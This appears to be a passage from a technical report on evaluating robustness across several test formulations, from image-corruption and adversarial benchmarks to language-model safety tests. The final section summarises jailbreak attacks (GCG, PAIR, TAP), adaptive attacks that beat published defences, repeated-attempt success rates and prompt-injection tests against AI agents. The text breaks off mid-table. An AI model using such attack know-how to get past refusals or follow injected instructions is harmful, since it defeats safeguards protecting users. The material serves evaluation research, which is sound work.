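DeepAugment, which creates training images by perturbing another network's internals, did best on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions and worst on the two new groups. Three of the four networks did worse than the standard one on both new groups. Testing only on ImageNet-C would not have revealed these weaknesses.

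Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with nothing already there. This rule would give variety, but an evaluator may have good reason to include three kinds of blur if all three are common in a camera's images. The overlap score averages two fractions, one for each direction, and an evaluator should look at both in case training on one corruption helps with the other but not the reverse. Computing the scores for ImageNet-C took thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The scores also describe only one way of training, so a developer who optimises differently may still improve on one of two overlapping tests without improving on the other.

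### Full, partial and no knowledge

Varied tests lose much of their value if the developer has trained on all of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a knowledge set. Let K be the set of attacks the system will face in the test. The knowledge set, K_learner, contains the attacks whose details the developer may use to train the model or choose between versions of it. There are three cases.

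| Case | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | K_learner = K | The developer trains against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, and the evaluator tests those three |
| Partial knowledge | The sets differ but have some attacks in common | The evaluator tests the same three and also warps the image |
| No knowledge | The sets have nothing in common | The developer prepares for faint pixel changes, and the attacker uses stickers |

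If the developer knows the whole suite, it becomes the new specification, because the developer can optimise union accuracy over three attacks as directly as accuracy under one. A high score is then poor evidence of how the system will handle other edits people might make to a banned photograph.

Under this definition, an attack belongs to the knowledge set even if the developer uses it only to pick the best of twenty versions and never trains on it. This boundary is hard to enforce in practice. Dai and colleagues place one defence in the no-knowledge case because it trains on random changes instead of adversarial ones, but its designers could have read about the attacks and chosen their method accordingly.

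Dai and colleagues tested sixteen defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine kinds at twenty strengths each. No model had trained on more than a small fraction of these attacks. As in ImageNet-UA, they scored each model relative to a network trained on the attack in question. The best average score was 67.76, from a model trained on three norms, but a model of the same size trained only on ℓ2 changes scored 65.44. The best worst-case score was 3.30, the 3.3% mentioned earlier. That score is a percentage of the attack-trained network's accuracy, so the model's actual accuracy was lower still.

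In one of their experiments, training a network for longer against changes limited by perceived difference raised its average score but lowered its worst-case score. Elastic warping, a withheld attack, alone caused the fall, since the worst-case score for every other kind of attack improved. If the set of attacks had left out warping, longer training would have looked like an improvement.

### Tests that are new only in name

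Leaving a test out of training doesn't help much if the training data resembles it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images altered in various ways and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had seen. Training on geometric changes improved their performance a lot, while training on colour changes didn't, probably because the geometric method overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur.

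To measure the resemblance, they represented each alteration by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. They defined the distance between a training method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from that method. Across 512 training methods, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They used the closest sample instead of the average because training examples that resemble the corruption can lower the error even when they are rare. In one test, error on a type of noise stayed low until the share of training images with that noise was almost zero.

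Mintun and colleagues used the same measure to pick new corruptions far from those in the benchmark. Methods designed to improve robustness did much worse on them, although some still beat ordinary training. An evaluator can check in a similar way whether a withheld test differs from the training data. However, the distance depends on the network used to compute it, and it poorly predicted errors under brightness changes.

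*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports more favourable results. In its tests, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs, even though AugMix and DeepAugment exclude ImageNet-C's own corruptions from training. This is good evidence that artificial blur can stand in for real blur. But blur is among the corruptions ImageNet-C covers most heavily, so the result doesn't show whether the gains extend to conditions the benchmark lacks, such as a partly covered lens.

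### Ways to withhold a test

Developers can withhold formulations without outside help by using a leave-one-out design. With five formulations, they train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been left out once. The design is reproducible because everyone can see all five. However, it takes five training runs, and if the released model is trained on all five formulations, it will differ from every model tested. The results therefore describe the training method, not the released model. If the developer keeps revising the method after seeing the results, the left-out formulations also gradually enter the knowledge set.

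An outside organisation can instead keep a test secret. This prevents developers from training directly on the test, but other researchers can't reproduce the result or check the test for mistakes. If the test uses a faulty attack, every model would look robust, and Cinà and colleagues found that attacks vary greatly in quality. The organisation can reduce this problem by publishing the test once the results are final, but it then needs a new secret test.

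A secret test also leaks information every time a developer receives a score. Suppose it has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sets. These combined answers will be right on about 79% of the secret questions but only 50% of new ones. Few developers would do this on purpose, but repeatedly submitting models and keeping the changes that raise the score has a similar but milder effect. Organisers can limit the number of submissions or report rounded scores, but this also gives honest developers less feedback.

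A third option is to renew the test. Dai and colleagues plan to add new attacks to their ranking over time. This can catch systems that have adapted to the old list, but scores from different years can't be compared directly unless the organisers retest the old models. Adding one kind of attack at twenty strengths would require 320 new evaluations for their sixteen models. They had already dropped two of AutoAttack's four attacks to save time, and they found that larger image datasets required too much computation.

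Independent testers can design an adaptive attack, but they need access to the model, time and money, and they may lack the developer's knowledge of how it works. Independent tests are also not necessarily secret. RobustBench's organisers run the tests themselves, which protects against mistakes like those in Sabre's evaluation, but everyone knows which four attacks they will use. Once testers report a weakness, the developer may fix it narrowly, and the testers will need a different attack next time.

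### An experiment with withheld behaviours

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) come closest to directly testing how much difference withholding formulations makes. They trained language models on parts of CheckList, the collection of behavioural tests mentioned earlier, and tested them on the remaining parts.

A behavioural test suite checks how a system responds to inputs designed for one purpose. A single test case might be a negative film review that uses the phrase "not good". Cases that check the same behaviour, such as recognising negated praise, form a functionality. Related functionalities form a class, such as negation. The suites contain three types of test:

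- A minimum functionality test has a fixed right answer.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's religion, and requires the prediction to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, putting "I used to think" before a statement should not make a sentiment classifier more confident.

The experiment covered three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. For each task, Luz de Araujo and Roth started with BERT, an early pretrained language model. They trained the baseline only on ordinary examples of the task. They trained a second configuration on ordinary examples and then on the behavioural tests, a third on a mixture of both from the start, and a fourth on ordinary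 examples and then on the mixture.

They combined each of the last three configurations with eight training methods. Besides plain training, they tried a stronger penalty on large parameters and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Two methods retrained only the output layer, one throughout and the other as a first step. The last three treated each functionality as a separate environment and were designed to learn patterns that hold in all of them.

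The key part of the design is how much they withheld. In the "seen" condition, the model trained on some cases from every functionality and took its test on other cases from the same functionalities. In the other conditions, they withheld a whole functionality, a whole class or a whole type of test, and repeated the training until each had been left out. They combined the average pass rate on the tests, s_T, with the score on ordinary examples, s_iid, using the harmonic mean:

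$$G=\frac{2\,s_T\,s_{iid}}{s_T+s_{iid}}$$

This mean is low if either score is low, so a model that fails at its main task scores low even if it passes the tests. The table shows the results with plain training. The baseline never trained on any behavioural test, so its G is the same in every condition.

| Task and training | Ordinary examples | G, seen | G, new functionality | G, new class | G, new type |
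|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, baseline | 91.74 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 |
| Reviews, then tests only | 82.34 | 90.31 | 86.58 | 80.95 | 65.98 |
| Reviews, then mixture | 90.83 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 | 71.93 |
| Questions, baseline | 91.28 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 |
| Questions, then tests only | 89.36 | 93.29 | 80.05 | 75.75 | 73.72 |
| Questions, then mixture | 91.79 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 | 75.27 |
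| Passages, baseline | 84.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 |
| Passages, then tests only | 3.82 | 7.33 | 7.04 | 6.86 | 6.60 |
| Passages, then mixture | 83.41 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 | 62.94 |

The gain shrank as the withheld part became wider. Averaged over the three tasks, training on the mixture after ordinary examples raised G by 20.9 points in the seen condition, 7.4 on new functionalities and 1.5 on new classes, but lowered it by 1.7 on new types of test. An evaluator who withheld only individual test cases would have reported about three times the gain found on new functionalities.

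Whether naive training on behavioural tests generalises seems to depend heavily on the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that it generalises poorly, and the average over all tasks and conditions supports this, falling from 71.74 for the baseline to 56.21 after plain training on the tests alone. But the fall comes entirely from the passage task, where the model got almost every ordinary question wrong while still passing roughly nine in ten of the tests it had trained for. On film reviews, the same training improved results on new functionalities and classes.

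Mixing ordinary examples into the second stage recovered most of the loss, raising the average to 78.77. Adding more dropout gave the best result, 79.17, so the more elaborate methods added little to the mixture. In the passage task, none of the 24 combinations of configuration and method significantly improved on the baseline for new classes.

A withheld test is useful only if a bad system would fail it, and some models passed tests in trivial ways. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained one sentiment model on invariance and directional tests without any fixed answers. It labelled 95% of the film reviews negative, although only 47% were. It labelled almost none of the minimum functionality cases negative. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. Some directional tests were also nearly impossible to fail, because the baseline's average confidence was already 97% and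 could rise little further.

Withholding can also make a method look worse than it is. One functionality contains pairs such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which mean the same thing. Another has almost identical wording but uses relations such as lying to someone, where the order matters. A model trained on only one can learn that reversed names always mean "same" or always mean "different", and then fail the other completely. It does better when trained on neither. The failure is real, but a developer who trains on both would avoid it.

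The experiment's models were small by today's standards, and larger ones may generalise differently. The withheld tests came from the same suites as the training tests and often from similar templates, so even the results on new classes may be optimistic. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't recommend training on behavioural tests with current methods.

### What a little training on a test reveals

Developers will sometimes train on a test anyway, and the result can be informative about the test itself. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that did well on a standard dataset but badly on a harder "challenge" set, and trained them further on a small number of challenge examples. They distinguish three outcomes:

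| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model now does well on both sets | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix |
| The score on the original set falls | The two sets conflict, or one contains a misleading pattern |

Most of their challenge sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Two of them add an irrelevant phrase, such as "and true is true", to the second sentence. After further training on only 100 such examples, one model closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and challenge sets, and it remained good at the original task. Further training on examples with misspelled words barely helped.

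The same model also closed the whole gap on a set about numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples, although its score on the original set fell. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules can get more than 80% of that set right. For instance, 35% of its examples contain "more than" or "less than", and the correct answer to 95% of those is "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. A score on this set might reflect numerical ability in models that have never trained on it, but not in a model that has learned the rules.

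*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the third outcome in a task about tables of facts. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on altered examples but lowered them on the original test sets.

The first outcome is harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues suggest. A model that has learned to ignore "and true is true" may still fail on a different irrelevant phrase. Their new test examples came from the same challenge set as the training examples, as in the seen condition of Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment. An evaluator would have to withhold some other phrases to find out whether the model has learned to ignore irrelevant phrases in general.

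### A protocol for a hypothetical defence

Before training starts, the developer of the website with banned photographs could publish the requirement, which is to recognise banned photographs after any edit that leaves them recognisable to people. The developer would also state a size limit for each kind of edit and the threat model, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. The developer would compare the classifier with the same network trained on the same photographs without the defence, and would count only a gain of at least ten points as meaningful.

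| Use | Formulations | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 pixel changes | Train on the altered photographs |
| Tuning | ℓ1 pixel changes and colour shifts | Choose settings and the final version |
| Withheld | Warping and stickers | Nothing until the final version is fixed |
| Withheld | An attack that outside testers design for this defence, within the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits | Nothing until the final version is fixed |

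The outside testers first check that the withheld edits differ enough from the training and tuning formulations. They train small networks on each of those formulations and measure how much this helps with warping and stickers. If training on colour shifts protected a network from stickers almost completely, they would replace the sticker test. They also confirm that people can still recognise the edited photographs. They then run the withheld tests once, publish their code and report every result. The figures below are invented.

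| Test | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 94% | 90% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, developer's attack | 1% | 52% |
| ℓ1 changes | 4% | 38% |
| Colour shifts | 15% | 41% |
| Warping | 6% | 9% |
| Stickers | 11% | 30% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, testers' attack | 0% | 24% |

The testers' attack makes only changes within the limits the developer trained for, so the 52% was too high and robustness to those changes is at most 24%. The developer didn't use stickers for training or tuning, so the gain on stickers is good evidence that some robustness carried over. Robustness to warping improved by only three points, short of the ten-point minimum set in advance. The developer can claim partial protection against pixel changes and stickers, but not against edits in general.

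If the developer now trains on warped photographs, warping enters the knowledge set, and the next evaluation will need another way of distorting a photograph's shape that the developer has not used.

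## How should results on several formulations be combined?

The best way to combine results depends on who or what will alter the system's inputs in use. Suppose evaluators test two defences on the same images under three attacks:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Lowest | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 10% | 55% | 10% | Between 0% and 10% |
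| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Between 0% and 50% |

Defence A has the better mean, and defence B has the better minimum. The last column is union accuracy, and the three scores alone don't show which defence has the better union accuracy.

### Mean, minimum and union

Let c_k(x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly under attack k, and 0 if it doesn't. With n images and m attacks, the three measures are

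$$\text{mean}=\frac1m\sum_{k}\frac1n\sum_x c_k(x),\qquad \text{lowest}=\min_k\frac1n\sum_x c_k(x),\qquad \text{union}=\frac1n\sum_x\min_k c_k(x)$$

For any model, the mean estimates accuracy when the three kinds of change occur equally often. If they don't, the evaluator should weight each score by how common that change is. If attacks 1 and 2 are equally common, defence A has the higher weighted mean as long as attack 3 accounts for less than about 41% of cases. An unweighted mean also depends on how many versions of each attack the evaluator includes. Adding a near copy of attack 3 that produced the same scores would lower A's mean to 43.75% and leave B's at 50%.

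The lowest score identifies the weakest formulation. It is also the accuracy against an adversary who must use one attack on every image. Union accuracy is for a stronger adversary, who can try all three attacks on each image and use whichever works. It can't exceed the lowest score, and it has a lower bound too:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \mathrm{acc}_k-(m-1)\Big)\ \le\ \text{union}\ \le\ \min_k \mathrm{acc}_k$$

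The lower bound for defence B is zero. If all three attacks fail on the same 50 of 100 images, B's union accuracy is 50%. If attack 1 fails only on the first 50 images and attack 2 only on the other 50, B's union accuracy is 0%. The bounds are tighter when scores are high. Under attacks 1 and 2 alone, A's union accuracy lies between 55% and 75%. An evaluator needs the result for each image to find the actual value.

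The mean makes sense only if the attacks represent different conditions. When several attacks search the same threat model, as AutoAttack's four do, a failed attack doesn't measure how often the model will be right, and including it only raises the average. The four scores for Xiao's network average 43%, but the network withstood all four attacks on only 18.5% of images.

### Allowing for difficulty

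A score of 10% could mean that a defence is weak or that nobody can do much better under that attack. To separate the two, an evaluator can divide each score by the best accuracy anyone could achieve. That figure is unknown, so researchers estimate it by training a standard network against the attack in question. Dai and colleagues call the result the competitiveness ratio and report its average and its lowest value:

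$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{100}{m}\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{acc}_k}{\mathrm{acc}^*_k},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}}=100\times\min_k\frac{\mathrm{acc}_k}{\mathrm{acc}^*_k}$$

Here acc*_k is the estimated best accuracy under attack k. Suppose it is 80%, 75% and 60% for the three attacks:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 72.2 | 16.7 |
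| B | 62.5 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 |

A still leads narrowly on average. If the best accuracy under attack 3 were 55% instead of 60%, B would lead by 73.4 to 72.7. A small error in estimating the best accuracy can therefore reverse the ranking. Dai and colleagues estimate each best accuracy by averaging three training runs of an 18-layer network, so a defence that uses a larger network could score above 100.

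Dai and colleagues prefer these ratios because one very hard attack can pull every defence's union accuracy close to zero, which hides the differences between defences. But a good ratio doesn't mean a system is safe. If the best accuracy under some attack is 20% and a defence reaches it, the ratio is 100 even though the attacker succeeds on four images out of five. Users therefore need the accuracy itself, although the ratio helps developers see where known methods could do better.

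### Weak and strong versions of an attack

The strength of each attack also affects the comparison. Kang and colleagues, who created ImageNet-UA, found that a model trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping when the warping was slight, but failed when it was stronger. Their score, Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR), therefore covers six strengths of each attack a:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(a)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(a,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(a,\varepsilon_k)}$$

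Acc is the defence's accuracy at strength ε_k, and ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the estimated best accuracy. The overall score is the average UAR across the benchmark's six attacks.

Because UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, it gives more weight to the easier versions. Suppose an attack has two strengths, with best accuracies of 80% and 20%, and a defence scores 60% and 5%. The ratio of the sums is 65%, but the average of the separate ratios is 50%.

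Kang and colleagues also set rules for choosing the attack strengths. For ImageNet, the weakest is the largest change at which a network trained on the attack scores within three points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on unaltered images. The strongest is the smallest change that either lowers the trained network's accuracy below 25% or makes the images confusing to people. They double the strength repeatedly between these limits and keep the six values whose best accuracies most closely match those for the ℓ∞ attack. Without a rule like this, an evaluator could make a defence look good by testing mostly weak attacks.

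Many rankings still use a single limit on how much an attack can change an image. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied this limit from the RobustBench standard in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. They propose running several attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the model, and recording the smallest one found for each image. An evaluator can then use these sizes to plot accuracy at every limit.

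They then compare each defence's curve with the highest accuracy any defence in the comparison reaches at each limit. This doesn't require training a new network for every attack, but a defence can come close to these maximums only because the others are poor.

### How sharply accuracy falls

A developer who prepared for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 would not want accuracy to collapse at 0.51. The stability constant of Dai and colleagues is meant to detect such collapses. It compares each condition P₁ that the developer prepared for, including no attack at all, with every tested attack P₂ of similar difficulty:

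$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

The difficulty s of an attack is the error rate of the standard network trained on it. The comparison covers only pairs of attacks whose difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. Suppose the standard network's error is 40% on a known attack and 42% on a new one, but the defence's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%. Dividing the 40-point fall in accuracy by the 2-point difference in difficulty gives a constant of 20 for that pair. A lower constant is better.

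The constant becomes very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. One defence in the paper has a constant of 5,823, which would result from a 58.23-point fall in accuracy if the difficulties differed by 0.01 points. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.01 points is one image. A constant this large may reflect a real fall in accuracy, but its size depends on a difference in difficulty too small to measure reliably.

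The constant also depends on which attacks the developer prepared for. A defence trained without adversarial examples had a constant of only 1.75, partly because its only known condition was no attack, and few attacks are that easy. The MultiRobustBench website therefore advises comparing constants only among defences with the same training threat model. The paper's four models trained with ℓ2 changes had constants from 458 to 1,110.

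### What MultiRobustBench found

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues ran 2,880 evaluations covering nine kinds of attack, and ranked sixteen models by both average and worst ratio. Three kinds of attack use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, two alter the image's compressed JPEG form, two move pixels around, one shifts colours and one limits perceived difference.

The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked only fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio. They also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the best average ratio. The same three models led the worst-case ranking, but in reverse order, when Dai and colleagues instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest attainable accuracy, even if the two came from different attacks.

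Improving the average didn't reliably improve the worst case. Dai and colleagues trained a small network to resist image changes limited by perceived difference. Adding a million generated images to its training data raised its average ratio to 69.14, above every model in the published ranking, but barely changed its worst ratio. With ℓ2 training, the same extra data lowered the worst ratio.

Each of the sixteen models was less accurate under its most damaging attack than random guessing (10% on ten classes). *Auto-ART (2026)*, a review of robustness research, still lists worst-case robustness to several attacks as an open problem, although averages have improved. The benchmark's website was still using the same attacks in December 2025.

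Newer training methods may make the benchmark's rankings harder to interpret. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains on 21 kinds of attack and chooses one at each step based on recent gains and losses. The 21 include elastic warping, a JPEG attack and all three norms, so much of the benchmark would be in the developer's knowledge set.

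Their preliminary experiment also shows that training on one attack can reduce robustness to others, a loss that a rising average can hide. They took a model trained against ℓ∞ changes and briefly trained it further on one attack at a time, measuring accuracy under all the attacks after each round. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm-limited changes improved robustness to most of the other kinds, such as fog and blur, but training on those usually reduced robustness to norm-limited changes.

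### Is the worst-case verdict too harsh?

MultiRobustBench includes ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5, five times the limit used to train the ℓ2 models, and ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.1, roughly three times the usual training limit. A developer could reasonably object that no one had claimed robustness at those strengths. The comparison with guessing depends on these strengths, since accuracy under an attack can only fall as the permitted change grows.

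The models' weakness to warping is harder to dismiss. For elastic attacks, the best average ratio across all twenty strengths was 38.48, so even with the mild versions included, no model came near the score of a network trained on that attack. For the other attack that moves pixels, the best was 50.35. The attacks that set the worst ratios could be at least partly withstood, since a worst ratio of 3.30 means that a network trained on the attack scored about thirty times higher than the defence.

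The test is lenient in one respect, because it scores each model on the single attack that lowers its overall accuracy most. A real adversary might choose a different attack for each image, which could lower accuracy further.

A useless model can also have a high worst ratio. A classifier that ignored the image and always answered "frog" would have 10% accuracy under every attack, the same as random guessing. Yet its worst ratio would be at least 10, three times the best in the ranking, and its stability constant would be zero. Evaluators should report accuracy on unaltered images alongside any measure of robustness. They should also report the worst ratio separately for each strength, so readers can see whether a model fails only under extreme changes.

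### When rankings change for irrelevant reasons

Some evaluators avoid averaging scores and count wins instead. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such benchmarks to elections in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to benchmarks that combine rankings. With at least three models and three tests, and any pattern of rankings possible, no method can meet all three of these conditions:

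- No single test decides the whole ranking.
- If every test places one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

Counting wins breaks the third condition. Defence A beats defence B on two of the three attacks, so A ranks first. Two weaker defences, C and D, then enter the comparison, and each scores 40%, 40% and 30%. A beats both of them on attacks 1 and 2 but loses to both on attack 3, while B beats both on all three. A now has six wins and B has seven, so B ranks first, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

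Averaging scores avoids this, but a test has less influence on the mean when it separates the defences less. Suppose someone replaces the labels of 60% of the images in the first test with random ones. With ten classes, A's score on that test falls from 80% to about 38% and B's from 50% to about 26%. A still does better on that test, but its overall mean is now 41%, compared with 42% for B.

Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive changes of these two kinds. They measured sensitivity as the share of model pairs whose order reversed. They measured diversity as how much the tests disagreed about the ranking, on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (no agreement). Across benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96. The table shows three of these benchmarks.

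| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

In the eleven benchmarks that count wins, adding other models could also change the order of the leading models. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61.

These figures describe the worst changes the search could find, which sometimes left as little as 1% of a test's labels intact. When at least half of each test's labels had to be kept, the share of OpenLLM pairs that reversed fell to 13%. Zhang and Hardt also studied benchmarks that combine different tasks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, rather than several formulations of one requirement. The same arithmetic still applies, which is a problem for cross-specification evaluation because evaluators are advised to choose tests that a system could fail for different reasons. Such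 tests tend to produce rankings that disagree, and a single overall ranking is least reliable when they do.

### What to publish

The safest course is to publish the whole table, with accuracy on unaltered inputs and under each attack at each strength. Anyone who disagrees with the evaluator's weights can then apply their own. The evaluator should also publish a file with one row per input and one column per attack, recording whether the system was right in each case. Readers can compute union accuracy from this file and add columns for attacks invented later. For attacks that search for the smallest change that causes an error, recording the size of that change lets readers compute accuracy at any size limit.

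Readers can also use the file to estimate how much of a difference is due to chance. On 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 55% has a 95% margin of error of about three points. Comparing two defences image by image on the same test images often gives a smaller margin for the difference between them. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to understate a defence's true lowest accuracy. If defence B's true accuracy were 50% under each attack and each test used a separate sample of 200 images, its lowest score would average about 47%. These margins cover only the choice of test images. Retraining the same defence can also change the results, so developers should repeat the training where practical.

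The evaluator should choose the headline measure before seeing any results, because afterwards the developer of A would prefer the mean and the developer of B would prefer the minimum. Union accuracy is the obvious choice for the website with banned photographs, since someone uploading a picture can try several edits until one gets through. For a car's camera, which encounters fog and snow by chance, the evaluator could use a mean weighted by local weather records, and also report the lowest score in case the car is driven somewhere with different weather.

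## What do several tests show about language-model safety training?

Safety training often improves a language model's results on several tests at once, but by widely different amounts. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and not to deceive people. Researchers who alter images can limit the size of each change, but evaluators of language models have no comparable measure of how far one request is from another. They have to choose a set of requests, a way of presenting them and a way of judging the answers. Changing any of these gives a new formulation of the requirement.

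### From a rule to a test set

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, an early standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to carry out. They tried to leave out anything people often request for innocent reasons, such as an encryption function. Of the 510 behaviours, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 involve copyrighted text, 100 refer to an accompanying text and 110 refer to an image.

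For each behaviour y, an attack g produces N prompts, x₁ to x_N. The attack success rate (ASR) on a model f is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big)$$

where f_T(x_i) is the model's answer, cut off after T tokens (words or pieces of words), and c is a judge that gives 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Even changing the answer length T could shift the success rate by up to 30% with the judging methods of earlier papers, which searched answers for set phrases. Papers had used different lengths, so readers could not compare their results. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512.

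The researchers also tested the judge on answers that refuse at first and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. Many judges from earlier work did badly on these. Their own judge, a language model they trained, counts any clear attempt at the behaviour, even if the resulting code or instructions would not work, which separates a model's willingness to help from its competence. Another evaluator might reasonably count only answers that would actually help a criminal, and would report a lower rate for the same model.

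The evaluator can also vary the language of the request, the number of turns in the conversation, the kind of attack and the number of attempts. HarmBench's behaviours are split into a validation set of 100 and a test set of 410, and developers agree not to tune their attacks or defences on the test set. Since anyone can download both sets, the evaluator has to trust developers to keep to this agreement.

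### Training against one automated attack

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test R2D2, a form of adversarial training. During training, they repeatedly updated a pool of prompts with GCG, an automated attack that optimises text, and taught the model to refuse those prompts. The table compares the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, and with Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained against attacks written by people. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

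| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| PAIR, an attacking language model | 58.8% | 48.0% | 15.0% |
| TAP, an attacking language model | 66.5% | 60.8% | 14.2% |

R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 64 percentage points but TAP's by less than six. (The paper's main text gives 5.9% for GCG instead of 5.5%.) The success rate fell for every attack in the comparison, so some robustness carried over. But which model looks safer depends on the attack, since R2D2 does far better than Llama 2 under GCG and far worse under the other three.

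The kind of request matters even without an attack. When Mazeika and colleagues asked directly for the short, self-contained behaviours, 83% of requests succeeded for Zephyr and 1% with R2D2. When requests came with an accompanying text, 86% succeeded for Zephyr and 48% with R2D2. Someone who tested only short requests would have concluded that the model with R2D2 almost never helps with harmful requests unless it is under attack.

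Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different attacks. This may help, but a good score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks on twelve published language-model defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

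### The number of attempts

Someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot can try again after a refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. For the same model and attack, a developer could therefore report that the model resists 99% of attempts, while an evaluator who allows a hundred attempts could report that attackers succeed 63% of the time. The number of attempts allowed is part of the formulation, and a success rate is hard to interpret without it.

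The formula gives the wrong answer if requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works on one request in a hundred and never works on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt is again 1%, but even after a hundred attempts at each request, it succeeds on only 1% of the requests. The evaluator therefore has to test repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from the average. The attempts also need to differ if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as the models in HarmBench did. A person who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

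OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplied 1,810 attacks. The company estimated that, on average, an attacker who made 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

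These figures don't determine how often the attack would succeed with more attempts. If all scenarios were equally difficult and attempts were independent, an 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over a hundred. If the successes all came from a few scenarios in which the attack nearly always works, the rate over a hundred attempts would stay close to 8.5%.

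### What developers now report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, tests harmlessness and resistance to prompt injection in several ways:

| Test | Source of the prompts or attacks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
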